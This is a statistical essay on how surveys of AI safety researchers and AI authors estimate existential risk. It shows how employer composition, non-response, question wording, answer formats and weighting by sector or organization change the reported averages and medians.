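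The type of work doesn't explain MIRI's position either. All five of its respondents said they had done a lot of technical safety research, while three of FHI's respondents ticked neither research category. But among technical researchers alone, the gap on the research question is still 49 points.

### Seventeen people without an employer

The larger uncertainty comes from the 17 respondents who left the employer field blank. Their mean answer to the misalignment question was about 45%, compared with 37% for those who filled it in. Five of the 16 who gave single numbers answered at least 60% to the research question, a higher proportion than among those who named an employer.

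Some of them may have worked at MIRI, since seventeen of the survey's recipients worked there but only five respondents said they did. Others may have been former OpenAI staff, DeepMind researchers, or people at FHI who preferred not to say.

If none of the 16 people who skipped the affiliation question worked at MIRI, the share of variance on the research question that lies between MIRI and everyone else falls from 53% to 27%, because the non-MIRI group then includes several very worried people. If the five of them who answered 60% or more all worked at MIRI and the other eleven did not, the share rises to 67%. The share could also fall outside this range. The 53% depends heavily on where these 16 people worked, and they make up more than a third of respondents.

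Nonresponse is a separate problem. If the twelve MIRI recipients who didn't identify themselves had the same average view as respondents elsewhere, MIRI's mean on the research question would be 34% instead of 70%, and its lead would shrink from 51 points to 15. There is no particular reason to think those twelve were so much less worried than their colleagues, but the survey doesn't rule it out.

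Bensinger checked whether his own job at MIRI had made its staff more likely to answer. They were about 15% of recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. This is a small difference, although the check is also less reliable because some respondents left their employer blank. He also warned that respondents knew he put a high probability on AI risk and might have adjusted their answers. The between-organization share of the disagreement would be too high if his MIRI colleagues had leaned toward his view more than others did, and too low if people elsewhere had raised their numbers out of politeness.

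### The prediction that started it

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10% to a permanent and drastic loss of future value because the field had failed to solve a technical safety problem. The survey's research question was close to this, and 11 of the 19 technical or strategy researchers who named one of those employers (58%) answered above 10%. Bensinger reported the miss, attributed part of it to changes in the field since 2017, and said he should have hedged more when he repeated the claim.

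The miss depends on counting only answers above 10%. Five of the 19 respondents answered exactly 10%, and including them raises the count from 11 to 16, or 84%. The result also depends heavily on MIRI, where all five respondents answered above 10%. Only six of the 14 respondents outside MIRI did, so Carlsmith's doubt about the views of researchers elsewhere was reasonable.

In 2023 Bensinger cited a much stronger-sounding figure from the same survey, that 91% of respondents had given double-digit probabilities. This is accurate for the misalignment question if answers of exactly 10% count. However, his list of the organizations surveyed omitted FHI, which had the most identified respondents, and included DeepMind, which had none. A commenter objected that citing people who work on long-term AI risk without mentioning selection effects was like using specialists in the philosophy of religion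 to show that most philosophers believe in God.

Rohin Shah had made a similar complaint in his newsletter two weeks after the results came out. *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities* (Shah, 2021) called the survey's numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and asked readers not to cite the survey as showing that experts predict a 30% chance of doom. He was criticizing the estimates of the overall level of risk. The gap between MIRI and the others is more robust because it is so large and readers had predicted it, but it depends on five people's answers.

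## How much can the choice of whom to survey move the average?

Surveys of people who work on AI safety have produced median risk estimates from 10% to 30%, while surveys of AI researchers in general have repeatedly found about 5%. Part of this spread is a composition effect, a change in an average caused only by a change in each group's share of the respondents. In Bensinger's data, leaving out one organization moves the average by up to ten percentage points. Question wording and answer format also affect the estimates, and published results rarely allow readers to separate these effects from the composition effect.

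### Two surveys nine months apart

In August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's survey, another team sent an online questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe was 23%, and the median was 10%. Answers to Bensinger's misalignment question had a mean of 40% and a median of 30%. A member of the 2020 team gave its mean and median in the comments under *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, where the team and Bensinger tried to work out why their results differed so much.

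The 2020 survey's definition included misuse of AI, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Bensinger's question covered only misaligned AI. Going by the questions alone, the 2020 figures should have been higher, but they were lower. The 17-point gap between the means may therefore understate how differently the two groups saw the risk.

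The 2020 team's member suggested that MIRI explained some of it. In 2020, 1 of the 43 people who named an employer worked there, compared with 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey. When two groups keep the same means and only their shares change, the average changes by:

change in average = change in one group's share × gap between the two means

In Bensinger's survey, MIRI's respondents averaged 80% and everyone else with a named employer averaged 27.8%. If MIRI's share of these respondents fell from 5 in 27 (18.5%) to 1 in 43 (2.3%), the average would fall by 8.5 points, from about 37% to 29%, which is half of the difference between the surveys.

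People who named no employer account for another 2.6 points, because their high answers raised Bensinger's overall mean to 40%. Everything else accounts for the remaining 6 points, the difference between 29% and 23%. The calculation assumes that both groups would have given the same answers in 2020, and that few of the 32 people who named no employer that year worked at MIRI.

Composition explains much less of the difference in medians, because a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot while barely moving the median. Bensinger calculated that the respondents who named an employer other than MIRI had a median of 26%, more than twice the 2020 survey's 10%. Something other than the inclusion of MIRI staff must therefore explain why the typical respondents in the two surveys differed.

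### Invitations, wording and the list of answers

The 2020 team did not invite OpenAI or DeepMind. It invited some independent researchers and eight organizations that Bensinger's survey left out, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Partnership on AI. Including OpenAI can't explain Bensinger's higher average, because OpenAI's six identified respondents averaged only 21%.

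The two surveys also used different criteria for choosing respondents. The 2020 team looked for people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, while Bensinger asked only for research on long-term AI topics. He guessed that the 2020 sample therefore included more people who had made a careful forecast but mainly worked on something else, such as biosecurity.

Another possible cause is the wording. Bensinger asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and the 2020 team asked about an "existential catastrophe". A member of that team thought the two phrases meant nearly the same thing but that Bensinger's made the outcome sound more likely. Some respondents in 2020 may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, even though the team had defined it differently.

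Bensinger let people type any number, while the 2020 questionnaire offered 33 options, starting at 0.0001%. Fourteen options were below 10%, only two were above 90%, and the middle one was 20%. Bensinger argued that having so many closely spaced low options made low answers look normal. He also noted that he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to see an option as high as 65%, although he doubted that the order of the options mattered much.

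Answer formats can have very large effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) cites a forecasting study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how the question was asked. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey of AI authors, those who gave the very low estimates had seen examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts knows of no other study that found this effect, and people with quantitative training may be less affected. The 2020 list also contained no examples, so its effect was probably far smaller.

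The organizations surveyed, the definitions, the question wording and the answer format all changed between the 2020 and 2021 surveys, so nobody can say how much of the remaining gap each change caused. Randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question would separate the effect of wording from the effect of who was surveyed. Grace and colleagues did this with three questions about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One had no deadline, one covered only the next 100 years, and one covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI.

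The median answer was 10% for the version about losing control and 5% for the other two. Losing control is a narrower event than the one in the version with no deadline, so it can't be more likely. But the answers to these two versions differed less than their medians did. With no deadline, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 51% for the version about losing control. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share giving at least 10% crosses one half. A small change in who responds could double the median in the same way.

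All respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of very advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave an average of 9% to the extremely bad outcome, for which the example was human extinction. A random subset of them answered the extinction question without a deadline, and their mean was 16%. Because the subset was random, the difference comes from the questions and not from the choice of respondents.

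### Missing from the list and missing from the replies

Coverage error arises when the sampling frame leaves out people who belong to the field. OpenAI's staff were missing from the 2020 survey because the team never invited them, which is a coverage problem. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer hold different beliefs from the invited people who don't. Bensinger's survey did go to DeepMind, so if nobody there answered, that was non-response.

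The two errors have the same form:

coverage error = share of the field left out × (mean of those covered − mean of those left out)

non-response bias = share of invited people who don't answer × (mean of those who answer − mean of those who don't)

Leaving people off a survey's list, or failing to get answers from people on it, causes no error in the average if the missing people have the same average as the others, however many are missing. Payments and reminders can bring in more of the people on the list, but they can't reach anyone who isn't on it. The 2020 survey's 56% response rate was high for this field, but it didn't make up for leaving out OpenAI and DeepMind.

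The 27 people in Bensinger's data who named an employer averaged 37% on the misalignment question. The table gives the average with each organization left out in turn.

| Organization left out | Its respondents | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 28% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 37% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 38% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 42% |
| FHI | 10 | 44% |

FHI had twice as many respondents as MIRI, but leaving out FHI changes the average less because its mean was closer to everyone else's. The average without MIRI and the average without FHI differ by 16 points, even though 12 respondents are counted in both.

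### Who was invited to a 2026 summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 its organizers surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. These 59 attendees put the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 34% on average, with a median of 25%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 points, and nine people answered 70% or more.

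The question did not mention AI, so the answers are not strictly estimates of AI risk. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the downstream effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. The published results also don't group answers by employer, so readers can't calculate how much of this wide spread came from differences between organizations.

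The results started an argument about who had been invited. One commenter wrote that the organizers had heavily favored people who shared the outlook of the effective altruism movement and of two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. In his view, this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also objected that attendees had read memos by some of its most central members before the poll. One organizer accepted that his description of the guest list was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than he suggested, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. That part of the dispute was less about the probability of a catastrophe than about how to spend money and effort, which the survey also covered.

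Another commenter named five groups outside this cluster: people close to MIRI, supporters of a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study AI safety as a social and political problem, and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented.

If the summit covered 30% of the field, as estimated, then every 10 points of difference between the invited and the uninvited puts the reported average 7 points away from the average for the whole field. The direction is hard to predict, because more people from MIRI would probably have raised the average and more academics would probably have lowered it.

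The average in a self-selected audience can be even further from that of the wider profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that adapted a question from Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, but also lists a change in the question's wording, answers in ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI between the surveys.

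| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI conferences and journals | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% | 16% |
| AI safety and governance researchers | August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
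| Staff at AI safety organizations (Bensinger's survey) | May 2021 | Drastic loss of future value from misaligned AI | 30% | 40% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | By March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 40–60% | 51% |

People who have chosen to work on catastrophic risks, or to attend an event about them, tend to give higher numbers in these rows than AI researchers in general. But no two rows used the same question, so the differences between rows don't come only from who was surveyed, and the rows don't show a trend over time.

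### AI researchers at large

Field's survey found the same divide in how far people agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field doesn't give the number of people in each group, but the averages suggest that seven safety researchers and fourteen industry professionals answered. On all nine of the survey's statements, the safety researchers' mean is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, rounded), and the industry professionals' mean is a whole number of fourteenths.

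In a group of seven, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move the mean by 0.57. The gap between safety researchers and academics was 1.7, about four times what chance would typically produce in a group that size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The greater weakness is the sample's narrow coverage, since most of the seven came from the ERA:AI fellowship.

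*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a much larger survey. In the summer of 2024, the researchers emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, and they analysed 4,260 responses. An open question asked for the one thing that most worried respondents about AI. About 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). Because the question asked for only one worry, the 3% leaves out anyone who worries about extinction but worries more about something else.

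This 3% is the share of people who ranked one worry above all others, so it doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. If all 4,260 people put the chance of extinction at 20% but worried most about misuse, because they thought it certain to happen, the survey would have reported 0%. Someone who puts extinction at 1% might still name it first because it would be so much worse than the other risks. The result is therefore compatible with many median risk estimates, including 5%.

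The result also depends on how the team grouped the answers. Another 4% of responses were about alignment and control, and 2% were about the development of superintelligent or sentient systems. Some of these people may have had a catastrophe in mind. Adding the percentages could count some responses more than once, because the team could give each response up to three labels.

About the same proportion of respondents in academia and industry named existential risk, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a post by Karanam, the team member who read and labelled most of the responses. Grace and colleagues also found a median of 5% for extinction in both sectors, and the academics and industry professionals in Field's sample were much closer to each other than to the safety researchers. Working in industry therefore seems to make little difference to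 these beliefs among AI researchers in general. These results don't show that safety staff at the leading AI companies agree with those at universities, because both groups are a tiny part of the samples.

More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People with very different risk estimates can share this policy preference. Someone who puts the risk at 3% may think that is high enough to justify a slowdown, while someone who puts it at 30% may oppose one because they expect less careful developers to carry on.

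### Conference authors as a broad frame

Grace and colleagues' survey had the clearest sampling frame of any discussed here. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at one of five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They offered $50 for taking part and sent at least four reminders. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%. O'Donovan's team offered no payment and received completed questionnaires from about 5% of the people it invited.

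A clear sampling frame makes it possible to test whether the choice of venues matters. The 2022 round invited authors from only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round added four venues. Grace and colleagues report that authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions, but the detailed comparison they published is about when AI will reach various milestones. The two groups' predicted dates for AI that can outperform people at every task differed by only about three months. This is indirect evidence about risk estimates, because people can agree on dates and still disagree about danger.

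The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between the rounds, while the median stayed at 5%. Surveying authors from more venues is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Authors from NeurIPS and ICML were still 58% of the participants, and if they had continued to average 14%, the other participants would have had to average about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%.

Differences in who finished the questionnaire are another possible explanation. In 2022, only 559 of the 738 respondents answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If less worried people were more likely to quit partway through in 2022, the 2022 mean was too high.

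Even a complete list of conference authors is the wrong group to survey for opinion within AI safety, because it leaves out safety researchers who publish elsewhere and includes thousands of people who work on other things. It also leaves out some experts on AI's harms. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said the survey should have covered FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics.

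AI Impacts also ran a round in 2024, whose results were still to come when it published its *FAQ*.

### People who decline to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that AI would one day outperform people at every task. The question about five outcomes included this assumption, but the three about extinction did not. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such AI will be built, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it is, would put the overall risk from it at 5% but would have to answer 10%.

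Dietterich's refusal was also clearly related to his opinions. Mitchell didn't answer either, but only because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Non-response like hers causes bias only if busy people have different views from others.

The survey had a 15% response rate, and about 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If every non-respondent would have given less than 5%, the share among everyone invited would be about 9%. If they would all have given 5% or more, it would be about 94%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the people who didn't reply.

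Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part. None of this seems to have raised the estimates much, since risk estimates differed little by sector or seniority, and women were only about a tenth of both groups. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who had studied there gave a higher median probability of extinction (10%), so more responses from Asia would probably have raised the result.

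These checks can't detect a difference of opinion between two people of the same sex, region and seniority. AI Impacts therefore also points out that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left at the questions about extinction. It adds that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that the 5% did not result from worried people being more likely to respond.

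It is weaker evidence about sceptics who stay away, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts thinks they could be at most something like 10% of non-respondents. If they were 10% and would all have answered below 5%, while the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the share answering at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. But AI Impacts based its figure on only twelve people who explained why they had declined the 2024 survey, two of whom mentioned concerns about what such research leads to. If one in six non-respondents were sceptics of this kind, the share would fall to just under 50% and the median would fall below 5%.

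### Why sorting makes both errors larger

When every organization contains the same mix of beliefs, a survey can leave one out without changing the expected average. The more researchers sort themselves into organizations by belief, the larger the error from leaving one out. In the three-to-one arrangement of eight researchers, A's mean is 20%, B's is 40% and the field's is 30%, so a survey of only A is 10 points too low. If A's one worried researcher moves to B, A's mean falls to 10% and the survey is 20 points too low.

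Someone who surveyed only A before and after the move would report that average risk estimates had halved. A survey of only AI companies could mislead in the same way if worried staff left for nonprofits, as Bengio has urged them to.

The size of the error follows directly from the between-organization variance. If w is the share of the field left out, and the covered and omitted parts are treated as two groups, then:

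size of coverage error = √(between-group variance) × √(w / (1 − w))

Before the move, the variance between A and B is 100 and w is 1/2, which gives 10 × 1 = 10 points. After it, the variance is 240 and w is 5/8, which gives about 15.5 × 1.29, or about 20 points.

Non-response has a similar effect when staff at some organizations are more likely to reply than staff at others. Suppose the survey invites all eight people, but B's staff are half as likely to reply as A's. Weighting each person by their chance of replying gives an expected result of 26.7% in the three-to-one arrangement and 24.5% after the worried researcher moves, so the error grows from 3.3 points to 5.5.

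Sorting increases non-response bias when participation depends on where people work, for instance because one employer forbids its staff to answer surveys or because a survey relies on a representative at each organization to pass it on. It makes no difference if worried people are half as likely to reply wherever they work. The same calculation then gives 23.3% in every arrangement, because the result depends only on the list of beliefs.

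As people sort into organizations by belief, colleagues' answers become more alike, which makes a survey's average less precise even if the survey chooses organizations at random and everyone invited answers. Suppose a survey picks ten organizations from a large field and ten people at each. If a quarter of the field's variance lies between organizations, the average of the 100 replies is about as precise as one from 31 people chosen independently. If half does, it is about as precise as one from 18.

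## How should labs, nonprofits and universities be weighted in one average?

Even if a survey reached every AI safety researcher, the field's average would depend on how much weight each answer gets. In the data from Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, the mean answer to the misalignment question is 37% if everyone who named an employer counts equally, and 40% if every organization counts equally. Other defensible weightings put the mean as low as 32% or as high as 45%.

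All of these averages have the same form. If m_j is the mean estimate at organization j and W_j is the weight that organization receives, with the weights adding up to 1, then:

weighted average = Σ W_j m_j

### Who gets how many votes

Under one person, one vote, an organization's weight is its share of the field's researchers. The result is the average of all researchers' answers, so it suits anyone who wants to know what the profession believes. It stays the same when researchers change employers without changing their minds, but selective hiring into the field can shift it even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. A hundred colleagues who regularly hear the same arguments may also provide less evidence about the risk than a hundred people who formed their views independently.

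Giving each organization one vote deals with that last problem, because all those colleagues together count once. The average then shows what staff at the average organization believe. But the result depends on what counts as an organization. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organizations that do technical AI safety work and estimates how many people each employs. Two of the entries are individuals, including Roman Yampolskiy, whose 99% is the highest risk estimate that Field cites. He would have the same weight as Anthropic's 40 safety researchers combined. With 67 active organizations on the list, his answer would contribute about 1.5 percentage points to the average. If all 604 people on the list counted equally, it would contribute less than 0.2 points. An average of organizations can also change when people switch jobs, even if nobody's beliefs change.

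A third option gives each sector (AI companies, nonprofits and universities) a third of the weight. Each sector has its own pressures. Company staff may hold shares in their employer, and a nonprofit may depend on donors who already fear a catastrophe. Equal weights stop the largest sector from dominating the average, and they can be used even when nobody knows how large the sectors are. But they are arbitrary, because adding government as a fourth sector would cut the weight of each of the others from a third to a quarter, even if governments employed only a handful of safety researchers.

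Weights can also be based on expertise, which makes sense for an outsider deciding what to believe. Somebody who has spent years studying how AI systems fail probably knows more about the danger than a new recruit. But nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so whoever sets the weights has to rely on credentials or on their own judgment of who argues well.

Weighting people by influence is better for predicting what AI companies will do, because a manager who can hold back a release affects those decisions more than a doctoral student does. But influence is not evidence of good judgement, and outsiders can rarely tell who has influence. If Samuel Marks is right that senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more concerned, weighting by influence would raise Anthropic's mean level of concern.

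In the comments under *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, Michael, one of the readers who had predicted that MIRI would stand out, expected the survey to give MIRI too much weight. Michael trusted MIRI's judgement at least as much as any other single group's, but gave it less than a third as much weight as all the others combined, or less than a quarter of the total. MIRI supplied 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so the survey did not overweight it by Michael's stated limit, although Michael's preferred weight may have been well below that limit.

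### Reweighting the 2021 answers

The five organizations in the 2021 data can be grouped into three sectors. OpenAI is the only lab, with a mean of 21% on the misalignment question. The nonprofits are MIRI, at 80%, and Open Philanthropy, at 35%, which average 58% when weighted equally. The university groups are FHI, at 27%, and CHAI, at 39%, which average 33% on the same basis.

If labs get 60% of the weight, nonprofits 25% and universities 15%, the average is:

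0.60 × 20.7 + 0.25 × 57.6 + 0.15 × 32.9 ≈ 32%

The next table compares this with other choices. The 60/25/15 and 20/60/20 weights are illustrative and do not estimate the field's real make-up.

| How the answers count | Mean | MIRI's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent equally | 37% | 19% |
| Each organization equally | 40% | 20% |
| Each sector equally | 37% | 17% |
| Labs 60%, nonprofits 25%, universities 15% | 32% | 12.5% |
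| Labs 20%, nonprofits 60%, universities 20% | 45% | 30% |
| Each respondent equally, without MIRI | 28% | 0% |

The mean rises with MIRI's share of the weight. Moving from 60/25/15 to 20/60/20 shifts weight from companies to nonprofits, and most of the effect comes from the extra weight this gives to five people at MIRI. If Open Philanthropy alone represented the nonprofits, the two sets of weights would give means of 26% and 32%, and the difference between them would shrink from 13.5 points to 5.7.

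Weighting respondents equally within each sector, instead of weighting organizations equally, barely changes either average. The 60/25/15 average stays at 32%, and the 20/60/20 average rises by less than a percentage point, to 46%.

The lab sector is the weakest part of the calculation because it consists of only six people, all at OpenAI. Under the 60/25/15 weights, each of their answers makes up a tenth of the average for the whole field. One answered 2% and three answered 30%. If the person who answered 2% had also answered 30%, the average would have been almost three points higher. The six also stand in for staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who may have held quite different views.

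Someone who chose the sector weights after seeing these answers could produce any average from 21% (counting only the lab) to 58% (counting only the nonprofits). An analyst can guard against this by publishing the weights before collecting the answers.

### Scaling respondents to the real field

For anyone who wants one person, one vote, the weights are a matter of fact. The sample may contain too many people from one sector and too few from another, and post-stratification corrects this by scaling each group to its known share of the population. Each respondent in group h receives:

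weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the respondents

Six of the 27 respondents (22%) worked at OpenAI. If labs employed 60% of the field, nonprofits 25% and universities 15%, each OpenAI respondent would count as 2.7 people, each nonprofit respondent as 0.75 and each university respondent as about a third, keeping the total at 27.

Post-stratification corrects the balance between sectors, but not a bias within one of them. If the OpenAI staff who replied were less worried than those who did not, giving them more weight increases the overall error. It also can't scale up a group with no respondents, such as DeepMind's staff in the 2021 data, so an analyst has to merge that group with another.

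Uneven weights also make an average less precise, because it then depends heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish's approximation for this is:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The 60/25/15 weights give an effective sample size of about 15. If opinion varied equally within each sector, the weighted average of the 27 answers would be about as precise as an unweighted average of 15.

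### How many safety researchers are there?

Pollsters can use census figures to weight a national survey, but the AI safety field has no census, and not all AI companies publish their safety staff numbers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies how many full-time technical staff they had on each safety team. It gave examples of qualifying work, such as evaluating dangerous capabilities and studying the inner workings of models, and asked companies to count each person once and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. One company replied that the information was confidential.

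A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies, but only five returned its questionnaire: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. The index also reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A register built from company replies would therefore have large gaps.

McAleese estimated the number of staff at each organization by looking at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and research output, then making what he called an intuitive guess. His estimates for 2025 came to 604 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Two half-time employees make one full-time equivalent. In 2022 he had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

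The technical list has 40people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, which together make up 15% of the total. Including non-technical staff lowers the companies' share to about 10%, because McAleese counted only 20 non-technical staff at OpenAI and DeepMind and none at the other labs.

Olson (2026) gives a newer and very different count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports it as roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The summary also mentions a figure of about 200 for OpenAI alone, more than thirteen times McAleese's 15.

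OpenAI may have hired more safety staff between the two counts, but different definitions probably explain much of the difference. McAleese included only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Mentat notes that Olson's figure leaves "safety" undefined, and that the word can cover anything from alignment research to trust-and-safety teams that deal with product abuse.

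| Who counts as a safety researcher | Lab staff | Everyone | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and non-technical staff, by McAleese's count | 110 | 1,104 | 10% |
| Technical staff only, by McAleese's count | 90 | 604 | 15% |
| The same, with Olson's total for four labs | 378 | 892 | 42% |

The 42% figure is probably too high because it uses a broad definition for the labs and a narrow one for everyone else. Using the broad definition for everyone would add many people outside the labs, especially academics. Most safety papers now come from outside the dedicated safety organizations. Of 954 safety papers from two large machine-learning conferences in 2026, only about 150 were backed by a known safety organization or funder.

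The 15%, however, may be too low. Commenters on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* were surprised at the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another pointed out that McAleese had revised his figures for earlier years upward, and suggested the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese attributed some of the revision to a simpler model, which assumed each organization had always been its present size. An undercount doesn't affect post-stratification if every sector is short by the same proportion, because the shares stay the same.

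These headcounts can replace the illustrative weights. The technical list contains roughly 90 people at labs, 130 at universities and 333 at nonprofits and startups. It also contains about 50 in government, nearly all at the UK's AI Security Institute, the largest entry on the list. Leaving out government, which fits none of the three sectors, and grouping startups with nonprofits gives weights of 16% for labs, 60% for nonprofits and 24% for universities. With these weights, the average of the 2021 answers is 46%. Using Olson's total instead raises the labs' weight to 45% and lowers the average to 37%. The average therefore differs by nine points depending on who counts as a safety researcher at four companies.

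Neither figure is a good estimate of what the field believes now, because both weight answers from 2021 by recent headcounts. In both, MIRI and Open Philanthropy also represent all the nonprofits and startups on the list, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, which did not exist in 2021. According to McAleese, FHI closed in 2024 and MIRI ended its technical research the same year.

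### Why readers can't reweight medians

If a survey publishes the mean for each sector, readers who prefer different headcounts can calculate their own overall average. A sector's mean multiplied by its headcount gives the sum of its answers, and these sums can be added together and divided by the total headcount. The overall median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, can't be calculated from the sector medians in this way.

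In the 2021 data, the median answer to the misalignment question was 70% at MIRI and 26% among the other respondents who named an employer. Weighting these two medians by group size gives 34%, but the median of all 27 answers is 30%.

No formula can reliably calculate the median of all respondents' answers from only the median and size of each group. Suppose three people at one organization answer 5%, 10% and 15%, and three at another answer 45%, 50% and 55%. The organizations' medians are 10% and 50%, and the overall median is 30%. If the person who answered 15% had said 90% instead, the organizations' medians and sizes would be the same, but the overall median would rise to 47.5%.

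Calculating a reweighted median requires the individual answers. The median is the answer at which the weights, added up from the lowest answer, reach half of the total weight. For the 2021 answers, the 60/25/15 weights give a median of 30% and the 20/60/20 weights give 50%. The median moves further than the mean because many respondents answered exactly 30% or exactly 50%, and only two gave answers in between.

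### How precise is the average?

The precision of an average depends on both how many people answered and how the survey's organizations were chosen. If researchers pick organizations at random from a larger field and then question people at each, the organizations are clusters. Colleagues tend to give similar answers, so each additional colleague adds less information than a respondent from another organization would.

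Suppose individual answers have a variance of σ² and the correlation between two colleagues' answers is ρ. This correlation is roughly the between share after correction for chance. Adding up the answers of b colleagues gives a total whose variance consists of b terms of σ², one for each person, and b(b − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of colleagues. Dividing by b² gives the variance of their mean:

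variance of the mean = (σ²/b) × (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

For b unrelated people, the variance would be just σ²/b. The other factor is the design effect, which measures how much the clustering inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

With forty people from five organizations, b is 8. If ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.4 = 3.8, so the forty answers carry as much information as 40/3.8, or about 10.5, independent ones. In the 2021 data, answers to the misalignment question had a standard deviation of 27 points. With that spread, the average of forty independent answers would have a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of 4.3 points, compared with 8.3 points for the clustered answers.

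Interviewing more people at the same five organizations hardly helps. Even an unlimited number of interviews at each would give no more information than interviewing 5/0.4, or 12.5, independent people. Spreading the same forty interviews over twenty organizations, with two people at each, would be equivalent to interviewing about 29 independent people.

Suppose the five organizations make up the entire field and the survey draws people from each in proportion to its size. The organizations are then strata, meaning groups that the survey always includes. Unlike a cluster sample, this survey can't happen to pick mostly organizations with high means, so its sampling error comes only from disagreement among colleagues and not from the gaps between organizations. If ρ is 0.4, that disagreement makes up about 60% of the total variance, and the forty answers are as precise as 40/0.6, or about 67,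 independent answers drawn without regard to employer. The standard error falls to 3.3 points.

The same forty answers can therefore be as informative as answers from about ten independent people or about 67, depending on whether the five organizations are a sample of the field or all of it. Sorting widens this gap because it makes the average less precise when only a few organizations are sampled, but more precise when every organization is covered.

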